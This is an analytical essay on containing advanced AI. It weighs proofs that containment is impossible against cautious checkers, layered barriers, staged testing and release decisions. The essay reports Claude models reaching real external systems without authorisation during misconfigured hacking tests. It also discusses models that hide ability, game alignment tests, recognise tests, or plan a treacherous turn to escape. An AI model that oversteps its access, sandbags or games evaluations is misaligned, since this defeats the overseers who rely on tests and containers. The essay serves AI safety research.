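Such a system still needs an incentive to give good answers. One way is to seal a random selection of its answers, compare them with the truth later and reward the system only for those. For example, if the system predicts next month's rainfall and nobody reads the sealed prediction, it cannot influence anything, so the system scores best by being accurate. This works only if the system's goal is the score and not something that happens after it shuts down, so the method depends on the system's goals as well as its isolation. It also suits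 questions that people can eventually answer without using the system's reply.

The second design, a low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Suppose doctors ask it which of sixteen treatments to give a patient, and all sixteen have already passed every safety test. The answer carries four bits, and even the worst choice is a treatment the doctors would have been willing to use. By contrast, the "yes" about the bridge carried only one bit but could lead to a collapse.

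This improves on both of Yampolskiy's limits in one respect, because people examine the possible consequences before the system replies and do not have to detect a lie afterwards. The system may still choose badly from the list, so people lose some of the benefit, and answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Because someone has to draw up the list, the design can help people choose among existing ideas but cannot give them a new one.

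## Whether containment can be proved impossible

The weaknesses of existing designs leave open whether a better one would work. Chalmers thought confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, but he based this on a judgement about how observers would behave. Other writers claim to have a mathematical proof. The best-known version, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), relies on a famous result about ordinary computer programs.

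### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number does not. Running a program can show that it halts, but not that it never will, because a program that is still running after a year might finish later.

It can be hard to tell whether even a short program will halt. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. It would halt only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who knew whether it halts would know whether the conjecture is true. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version of this program written as a Turing machine with only 25 states. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer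 that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and the number of states measures the size of its rule table.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A common version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect halting checker.
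2. Write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. The new program then does the opposite. It runs for ever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "does not halt".
3. Give the new program its own text. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program runs for ever. If the answer is "does not halt", the program stops.
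4. The checker is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure finishes with the right answer in every case. A procedure might still get nearly every case right, and people can easily predict many individual programs, such as the countdown.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which people can state precisely what would keep everyone safe. They define Harm(*R*, *D*) as a procedure that returns TRUE if running the program *R* on the input *D* would harm people, and FALSE if it would not. They then describe a program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which has two instructions:

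1. Run the program *T* on the input *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

*T* cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is a calculation with no connection to the outside. The harm comes from the second instruction, which the computer reaches only if *T* finishes. Suppose that *T* is the Goldbach program and that HarmHumans() opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. The town then floods if, and only if, the conjecture is false.

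The proof then takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Then it gives the right answer for HaltHarm, whatever *T* and *I* are.
3. HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. So Harm would reveal whether any program halts on any input.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, and Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is more general. It states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many instructions it has.

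### From harm to containment

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment through a second procedure, Control(*R*, *D*), which disables a program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE. Since nobody can build a Harm that always works, nobody can build this Control either. To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent system can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can include anything that machine might receive, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

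The proof hardly depends on intelligence. An ordinary laptop could simulate any Turing machine if it had enough memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect such a machine. If the proof showed that a superintelligence must escape, it would show the same about that person. They also note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt, reasonably, that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence, but this doubt isn't part of the proof.

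The argument also requires a strong version of the assumption about simulation. The conclusion follows if the system actually runs whatever program its input describes, including the harmful part. A system that could do this but never does is harmless on every input, so the correct answer for it is always FALSE.

The definition of Control matters even more, because it requires stopping every harmful program while letting every harmless one run. A switch that is always off would stop every harmful program, and it fails the definition only because it stops the harmless ones too. Yampolskiy's confinement problem doesn't require that harmless programs run, since it concerns unauthorised exchange across a boundary. An air gap or a sandbox enforces a boundary without anyone judging whether a program is harmful, so the theorem is irrelevant to whether the boundary will hold.

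Even the program in the proof is easy to contain in the everyday sense. The operators can disconnect the floodgates and let *T* run indefinitely. If *T* halts, the command to open the floodgates has no effect, so the operators never have to find out whether it will halt. A monitor that blocks the command when the program issues it would also work.

This is so easy only because HarmHumans() is a single, labelled operation. A wrong answer about a bridge's safety has no such label, so a monitor might let it through. That is a serious problem for containment, but the proof does not address it because it assumes that people have already specified harm exactly.

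The claim became more careful over time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) first set out the argument and called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" in its abstract, and its text allows for approximate solutions with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Those errors could include both clearing a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one, but a checker can avoid the first kind entirely if people accept the second.

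### A checker that errs on the side of caution

Suppose a program controls a drug pump, and any dose above 10 units is harmful. The program reads a sensor value *x*, which always lies between 0 and 4, and calculates the dose. The checker goes through the program's text without running it and works out, for each step, a range that is certain to contain the result. If it meets a loop, it assumes that the loop may finish and may leave any value in the variables the loop changes. It clears the program only if the whole range for the dose is 10 or below.

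| Program | Range the checker finds | True dose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose = 2*x* + 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | Cleared |
| dose = *x*(4 − *x*) | 0 to 16 | 0 to 4 | Rejected, though harmless |
| dose = 4 − (*x* − 2)² | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | Cleared |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then dose = 50 | 50 | 50 if the search ends, otherwise none | Rejected, perhaps needlessly |

The checker rejects *x*(4 − *x*) because it multiplies the largest values that *x* and 4 − *x* can take. Both maximums are 4, but the two can't be 4 at the same time. The checker accepts the next program, which is the same formula rearranged. A programmer who knows how the checker works can therefore often rewrite a harmless program so that it passes.

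The last program is a version of HaltHarm. The checker rejects it without determining whether the search ends, and would do the same for any other *T*. The checker always finishes and never clears a harmful program, provided it and the hardware have no faults. This is compatible with Turing's result because the checker sometimes rejects harmless programs, which a perfect Harm would never do.

Mathematicians have used the same approach on the halting problem itself. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled every five-state case. They reduced the task to 181,385,789 machines and used a proof-checking program to establish whether each one halts. Nearly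 all their methods replace the exact set of situations that a machine can reach with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set includes no situation in which the machine halts, the machine never halts. These methods did not work for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs, and some six-state machines remain unresolved.

Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than a busy beaver. That may be true of a system built without inspection in mind. But a much longer program can be easier to check than the difficult five-state machines if its author wrote it to be checked. Researchers found those machines by going through every possible rule table, rather than by designing them.

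People can also settle a case that once looked hopeless. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine whose halting depends on whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was open when they wrote, is true. In November 2026, the community around the proof-checking language Lean announced its full confidence in a proof of the hypothesis, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The halting problem remains undecidable, but people now know whether that machine halts.

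What people can prove about some individual machines is limited. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but nobody can prove that it never halts without assuming something beyond those axioms.

### What caution costs

A checker that rejects every program is safe but useless, so a cautious checker is worth having only if it approves enough useful programs. There is a proof that a cautious checker must sometimes reject programs that people can easily see are safe.

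Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a checker that may answer "don't know". It is accurate if none of its definite answers is wrong, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. In the simplest version of their proof, a program runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker declares that the program stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate checker can never declare that this program stops, because the declaration would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, even though the checker can't.

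Rejecting the program in this example loses little, because few people need a program whose only purpose is to contradict its checker. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a cautious checker would reject, and for a superintelligence the number could be very large. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a system meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. This is probably the most important practical objection to cautious checkers, but it is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from undecidability.

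Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. Their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, is about alignment (whether a system does what people intend), to which the same theorems apply. They stress that undecidability concerns an *arbitrary* AI system. Developers can instead start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety.

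A basic neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always halts, and in principle people could test it on every possible input. This becomes impractical as inputs get longer. An input of 20 bits has about a million possible values, but 100 characters of ordinary text take 800 bits, and the number of possible values has 241 digits.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. Every final output then satisfies the judge, however strange the network is. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and they concede that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice. A strict judge may also replace so many answers that the system is of little use.

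### Systems that change themselves

The guarantee is also harder to keep when a program runs repeatedly and acts on its own results. Melo and colleagues note that an agent built around a language model may run forever even if the model finishes every answer, and that a judge of single answers guarantees nothing about the agent as a whole. They propose making the agent stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes the system decidable but limits how long it can work.

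In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a system that alters itself may leave the class its developers analysed. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, but then considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, if the rule can make a safe program unsafe, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve safety. This result is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe.

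People can certify lasting safety for a system that keeps changing what it does, although Gumbau Mezquita infers that they cannot. Suppose that the pump program rewrites its dose formula every night, and the pump adopts the new formula only if the cautious checker clears it. The first version is safe and so is every version that the pump adopts, so no dose will ever exceed 10 units, even if the program changes for years and nobody knows in advance what it will become. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if developers restrict the permitted changes enough, which would sacrifice some self-improvement. But Gumbau Mezquita counts only unrestricted systems as truly general, so the conclusion depends partly on how "truly general" is defined.

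Self-exploitation is a more practical threat to this arrangement. If a flaw let the program overwrite its own instructions, it could change itself without going through the checker, and the developers' proof would no longer apply to the running program. The container therefore has to keep the checker somewhere the program cannot alter it.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass any finite set of tests forever while misbehaving on inputs outside the set. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The paper extends the point to every checker that finishes in finite time, but the pump checker is a counterexample. It analyzes the program's text, so it covers every sensor value between 0 and 4 without testing any of them.

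### Uncontrollability and Haider's five limits

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, defends a much broader claim, that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that people can verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense, but much of his evidence supports only the second.

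His proof about direct orders, for example, uses the command "Disobey!" Obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa, so no system can follow every order literally. A human clerk could not follow this order either, but that would not mean the clerk was out of control. A container can hold a system whether or not the system can carry out contradictory commands.

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields, including voting theory, population ethics and physics. Many of these are real theorems, but they aren't about containment. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no voting method can combine people's rankings and meet several reasonable conditions at once. This is relevant to a system meant to serve everyone's preferences, but much less relevant to whether a confined machine can send a message out.

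He concedes that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, and that researchers could in theory avoid it by designing a particular AI to be safe, but he doubts that they will. A leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He takes this to mean a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, leaving a 91% chance that people will have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

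Workshop attendance is a very rough guide to who will build what. A system designed without much thought for safety is also not arbitrary in the sense the theorem requires. Its developers have one particular program, know how they trained it, and can choose the container it runs in. Yampolskiy may well be right that they will not make the program easy to check, but that is a prediction about people's choices and doesn't follow from any theorem.

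Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws heavily on Yampolskiy and on Alfonseca and colleagues. It groups the obstacles to containment into five limits, which differ a good deal in what they establish.

| Limit | Main support | What the support establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Gödel's theorem and the "Disobey!" order | Strong, consistent formal systems cannot prove every truth | Whether unprovable statements have any bearing on containment |
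| Indeterminacy | Disagreement among moral philosophers | People have no agreed moral code to program | Whether a barrier needs one |
| Incorrigibility | Models of agents that ignore or lose shutdown commands | Some ways of setting an agent's goals fail | Whether all of them do |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | A consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness | Proofs of particular facts about a particular system |
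| Incomputability | The halting problem | No procedure judges every program correctly | Cautious checkers, and barriers that judge nothing |

Haider's conclusion that no containment mechanism can be foolproof does not follow from Löb's theorem. Haider imagines an AI system that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and that has to design a more powerful successor. Because the system can't foresee everything the successor will do, it would rely on a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove that principle if the successor uses the same rules of proof or stronger ones. This is an obstacle for a system that is supposed to approve its own replacements, but the system may still be able to prove something narrower, such as that all of the successor's outputs pass through a filter.

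Haider's conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of complete control, which requires people to predict everything an AI system does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. The prediction requirement alone nearly rules out complete control, because people who could foresee all of a superintelligence's answers would have little reason to build it. Containment does not require such prediction. For example, the pump checker guarantees that no dose will exceed 10 units without predicting any dose.

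Even without the demand for prediction, complete control means safety in every possible scenario, including ones with faulty hardware or a mistake in the checker. No bridge or aircraft meets that standard. Yampolskiy insists on certainty because he holds that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. But in the same article he describes a compromise in which people give up some of a system's capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

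## What imperfect containment is worth

Few supporters of containment offer it as a permanent answer, so showing that a container would eventually fail does not refute most of them. Babcock and colleagues write that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". Supporters disagree about what it could achieve in the meantime.

Yampolskiy hopes containment will provide a delay. If a system has a 10% chance of escaping in any year, and a better container cuts this to 5%, the chance of holding the system for five years rises from 59% to 77%, but the chance of holding it for fifty years rises only from about 0.5% to 8%. The better container would be well worth having for a five-year project, but it would still probably fail to hold the system permanently. A delay also helps only if people have something useful to do in that time.

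Babcock and colleagues want to use imperfect containers to test and develop systems with better safety properties, namely value learning and corrigibility. A corrigible system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their attempts. They think that a system with both properties would not need a container, but that developers are very unlikely to get both right on the first try, so the container is there to make early mistakes survivable.

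This plan conflicts with the precaution of telling a system as little as possible about people, because value learning depends on such information. Babcock and colleagues suggest that some of this information might be enough to develop value learning but too little to enable manipulation. They don't rely on this possibility, though, and expect that developers will need protections that work even when the system knows a good deal about its operators.

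### Many weak barriers

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, takes the nuclear power station as his model. His container has four levels of defence: a design that fails safely, limits on the system's abilities with alarms to match, isolation, and measures for stopping a system that has already got out. He collects more than fifty ideas, and he accepts that nearly all of them can fail. What he hopes for is strength in numbers. If thirty measures each fail 90% of the time, the chance that all thirty fail is

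0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. This assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful when one system is attacking every barrier.

Even if we assume the measures fail independently, the same calculation shows why Turchin expects such a container to have a fair chance with a human-level system but perhaps not with a superintelligence. A fairly small drop in each measure's effectiveness can make a container that usually holds fail most of the time. If a more capable system defeats each measure 99% of the time instead of 90%, all thirty fail about 74% of the time. At 99.9%, they all fail about 97% of the time.

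Turchin therefore wants the container mainly to stop a system from becoming superintelligent. He thinks a contained system would struggle to improve itself in secret, because it would need methods that were simple enough for it to discover and that observers would not notice. For example, he expects that building a model of itself would more than double the system's use of computing power. He guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and safe, and that one equal to a thousand could break most defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation.

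Turchin also wants people to use the most capable systems rarely. If each question carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, people can ask a thousand questions and still have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100,000 questions, that chance falls below one in 20,000. He suggests asking a powerful oracle once for a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then using the program. This replaces many questions with one, but the answer is a long piece of software, which is much harder to check than a "yes" or "no".

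### The view that confinement is hopeless

Babcock and colleagues quote two writers who reject confinement more broadly. Vernor Vinge called it "intrinsically impractical", and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control".

Babcock and colleagues take Vinge to be talking about the long run, which makes his view seem compatible with theirs. But his imagined prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guards, so even if it needed years to plan an escape, they would have only minutes. Anyone who wants containment to gain time therefore has to say how fast the system thinks. Vinge leaves out that a system thinks only while its computer is running, so people can limit how much computation it does before they next check on it, though this would make it much less useful.

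Kurzweil's statement is too broad, since prisons hold plenty of intelligent people. He may mean that a lesser intelligence cannot control a much greater one. This claim is more plausible but needs an argument for how control would fail, like the one Chalmers gives about gatekeepers. The undecidability result can't provide that argument, because it rules out a perfect test for harmful programs, not a barrier.

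### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment measures by how much they burden the people who use them. Light measures are about as burdensome as using a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the system or make it harder to develop, and heavy ones severely reduce its performance or usefulness. In the later guidelines, Babcock and colleagues allow medium measures to raise costs within the same order of magnitude, or less than about tenfold.

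| Level | Example of a barrier | How developers limit what the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A virtual machine or a network firewall | They filter out sensitive material, such as manuals for the container |
| Medium | Real-time outside supervision, tested with drills | They let the system interact only with a virtual environment that has few clues about our world |
| Heavy | A few yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them | They run all its computation in a virtual world that provably reveals nothing significant about ours |

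The Mario player shows what developers give up at each level of containment. They lose very little by running it in a virtual machine. Under medium containment, they might also erase what it had learned about them after each run, which would be inconvenient if they wanted it to keep improving. Under heavy containment, they might learn only whether it had finished the game level. They could not watch it play, so they would have trouble working out why it had failed or whether it had found a bug.

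The guidelines define heavy containment differently, as containment that people can be confident would hold a superintelligence. The two definitions don't always cover the same measures, because a high cost is not evidence of security. One of the guidelines' examples is putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. That would be expensive and would make physical interference harder, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone who reads its answers.

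Earlier work concentrated on heavy containment because it assumed that the system was already superintelligent. Babcock and colleagues point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that this leaves most actual research uncovered. They write that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks. Its developers would not have put it in a heavy container, because they would not have known that they needed one. Their everyday light containment would have to hold at least until they noticed what they had built. I think this is the best reason to work on light measures, even though nobody expects them to stop a superintelligence.

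### Whether competition rules out heavy measures

Babcock and colleagues predict that heavy containment measures "will likely be out of bounds" in a competitive field, because anyone who used them would fall behind. Turchin, who is more pessimistic, estimates that his full container would take hundreds or even thousands of people, years of work and billions of dollars, and a new form of AI might immediately make it obsolete. He thinks rivalry leaves too little time or money for this, unless the work is done by a single international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, an idea he credits to Gary Marcus.

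Events in 2026 count against the simplest version of the claim, that competing companies will accept no serious delay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. But these delays were much smaller than those a heavy containment measure would cause. A two-week pause, such as OpenAI's in August, delays work once, while a measure that slows computation lengthens every training run.

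A company that slows down to adopt heavy containment measures loses ground to rivals that don't. It loses less if they slow down too. Competition is therefore a weaker objection to heavy measures that a law or an agreement imposes on everyone, provided that no serious competitor stays outside it.

Developers could also reserve heavy containment for a few tests. If 1% of a laboratory's computation ran at ten times the usual cost and the rest ran normally, the total bill would rise by only 9%. The limited information from such tests is a harder problem than their cost. Ten shuffled yes/no answers would be very little evidence of whether a system could carry out a week-long attack on a computer network. To find out, developers would have to give it the tools and freedom to act that heavy containment removes.

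### Testing whether testing is safe

Developers have to choose a container before they know what a system can do, and they find out largely by testing it. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". Turchin, who uses the nuclear industry as a model, notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a simulated accident.

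A test can be unsafe even if the system never defeats a barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic builds into its released models.

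Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The size of that search suggests how far current practice is from Turchin's thousand questions. The same outside partner built the tests that led to all four incidents, so its mistakes may have affected all of them.

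The models in these incidents did not have to escape, because the barrier that everyone relied on was missing. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about how well a proper container would hold. They are still an example of the circle, since people learned that the models could break into real systems partly because the models did it.

An obvious solution is to test systems in order of increasing capability. Developers would start with a system too weak to threaten its container, measure its capabilities, strengthen the container, and then test a slightly more capable system. They would know roughly what to expect from each new system based on the previous one.

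Suppose ability can be measured on a single scale, and a container holds any system below 100. The latest system scores 60, and each new one has scored about 10 points more than the last, so the container seems able to hold the next three. If the next system instead jumps to 110, the container fails at the first test. It can also fail without a jump if systems hide some of their ability. If the system that scored 60 was hiding 25 points and the next two do the same, their true levels will be 95 and 105. The second of these will defeat the container with a measured score of only 80.

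Experts disagree about how likely a jump is. In a soft takeoff, capability rises gradually and people can learn about it by experiment. Yudkowsky warns that even then, a system that passes human ability may start to make plans it could not make before. In a hard takeoff, capability rises very quickly after some critical point, perhaps because a system has become as good at AI research as its makers and keeps improving itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its own safety case, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

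Steady progress is hard to confirm. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. METR judged that the results fitted a roughly normal rate of progress, and a little further evidence from Anthropic supported this. That reading is sensible, but testing in steps was supposed to show that progress was steady, and here the usual rate of progress helped make up for what the tests could not measure.

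Hidden ability is probably less of a problem in the early steps, because a system has to be fairly capable before it can hide much. Turchin hopes to detect what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", the moment when a system decides to act against its owners. The system cannot conceal that decision before making it, so an observer might be able to read it for a short time, perhaps a millisecond. Turchin would choose designs that make this period as long as possible.

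His proposal assumes that the system's thoughts can be read and that there is a moment when it decides to deceive. There may be no such moment, because training could gradually teach a system to behave well whenever it seems to be under test, without the system ever forming a plan to deceive anyone. Cotra raises a similar doubt about the companies' alignment tests, writing that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

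Testing in steps still seems much better than testing in no particular order. It protects well against ordinary surprises if each container has a wide margin. But the measured level is least reliable for the systems most able to distort it.

### The dispute over release

If a system passes every test, somebody still has to decide whether to release it. According to Chalmers's *Reply*, Yampolskiy thinks people should never release it, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees. He thinks it is probably inevitable that someone will build an unconfined system with superhuman ability, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

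There is a good case for never releasing a system. People can reverse a decision to keep it in, but perhaps not a decision to let it out, and most of their evidence about it comes from a container that a hostile system would want to leave. But the policy fits badly with Yampolskiy's own modest claim for confinement, because a container that only delays an escape cannot hold a system forever. In the guidelines he later wrote with Babcock, he also says that a system with the right properties would not need containment. He could consistently hold both views if he thought that nobody could ever establish that a system had those properties, and his later work on uncontrollability suggests that he does.

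Chalmers's reply depends heavily on how close the rivals are. Take developers who are 90% confident that their system is benign and could raise this to 95% with another year of testing. During that year, there is a 20% chance that somebody else will release a system with only even odds of being benign. If the first system released settles everything, waiting gives

(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86,

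which is slightly worse than the 0.90 from releasing now. If the chance of a rival release is below about 11%, waiting is better. So Chalmers can be right about a close race and wrong about a developer with a long lead.

The assumption that the first release settles everything is also questionable. A hostile system could still appear a year after a benign one, unless the benign one could find and restrain it or help people do so. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that the benign system would come first. In the same reply, he discusses AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system that would stop others from building advanced AI too soon. Chalmers objects that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, so a more capable ordinary system would probably already exist by the time the nanny was ready. The same seems true of any system that its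 makers test until they trust it, because a less careful developer can skip the tests.

Turchin concludes that a well-contained system cannot take over the world but also cannot stop uncontained systems elsewhere, so careful boxing by one project gives an advantage to less careful ones. This seriously limits what any single container can achieve, but a careful developer still has reason to use one, since its own system might be the dangerous one.

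### Safety that depends on weakness

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, METR published an outside assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

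This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited capabilities.

Limited capability is a good reason to think that a system is safe, and for now it may be the best one available. But each more capable model weakens that reason, whereas a container that could hold a stronger system would remain useful. And if weak models have caused no catastrophe mainly because they were incapable of it, their record is little evidence that the same containers would hold a strong one.

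Developers may not notice when the reason no longer holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. That threshold doesn't concern escape, but it is relevant to containment because automated research could make the next models improve faster than the people who build containers expect.

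Developers have to strengthen containment before they have proof that they need to. It has to withstand the abilities they have measured, any they may have missed, and any the system gains before the next test. They can test containment by having their strongest available models attack it under close watch, but this only shows how it holds up against attackers of about that strength. With a much more capable system, they would be relying either on a barrier that nothing comparable had attacked or on the system not trying to get out.
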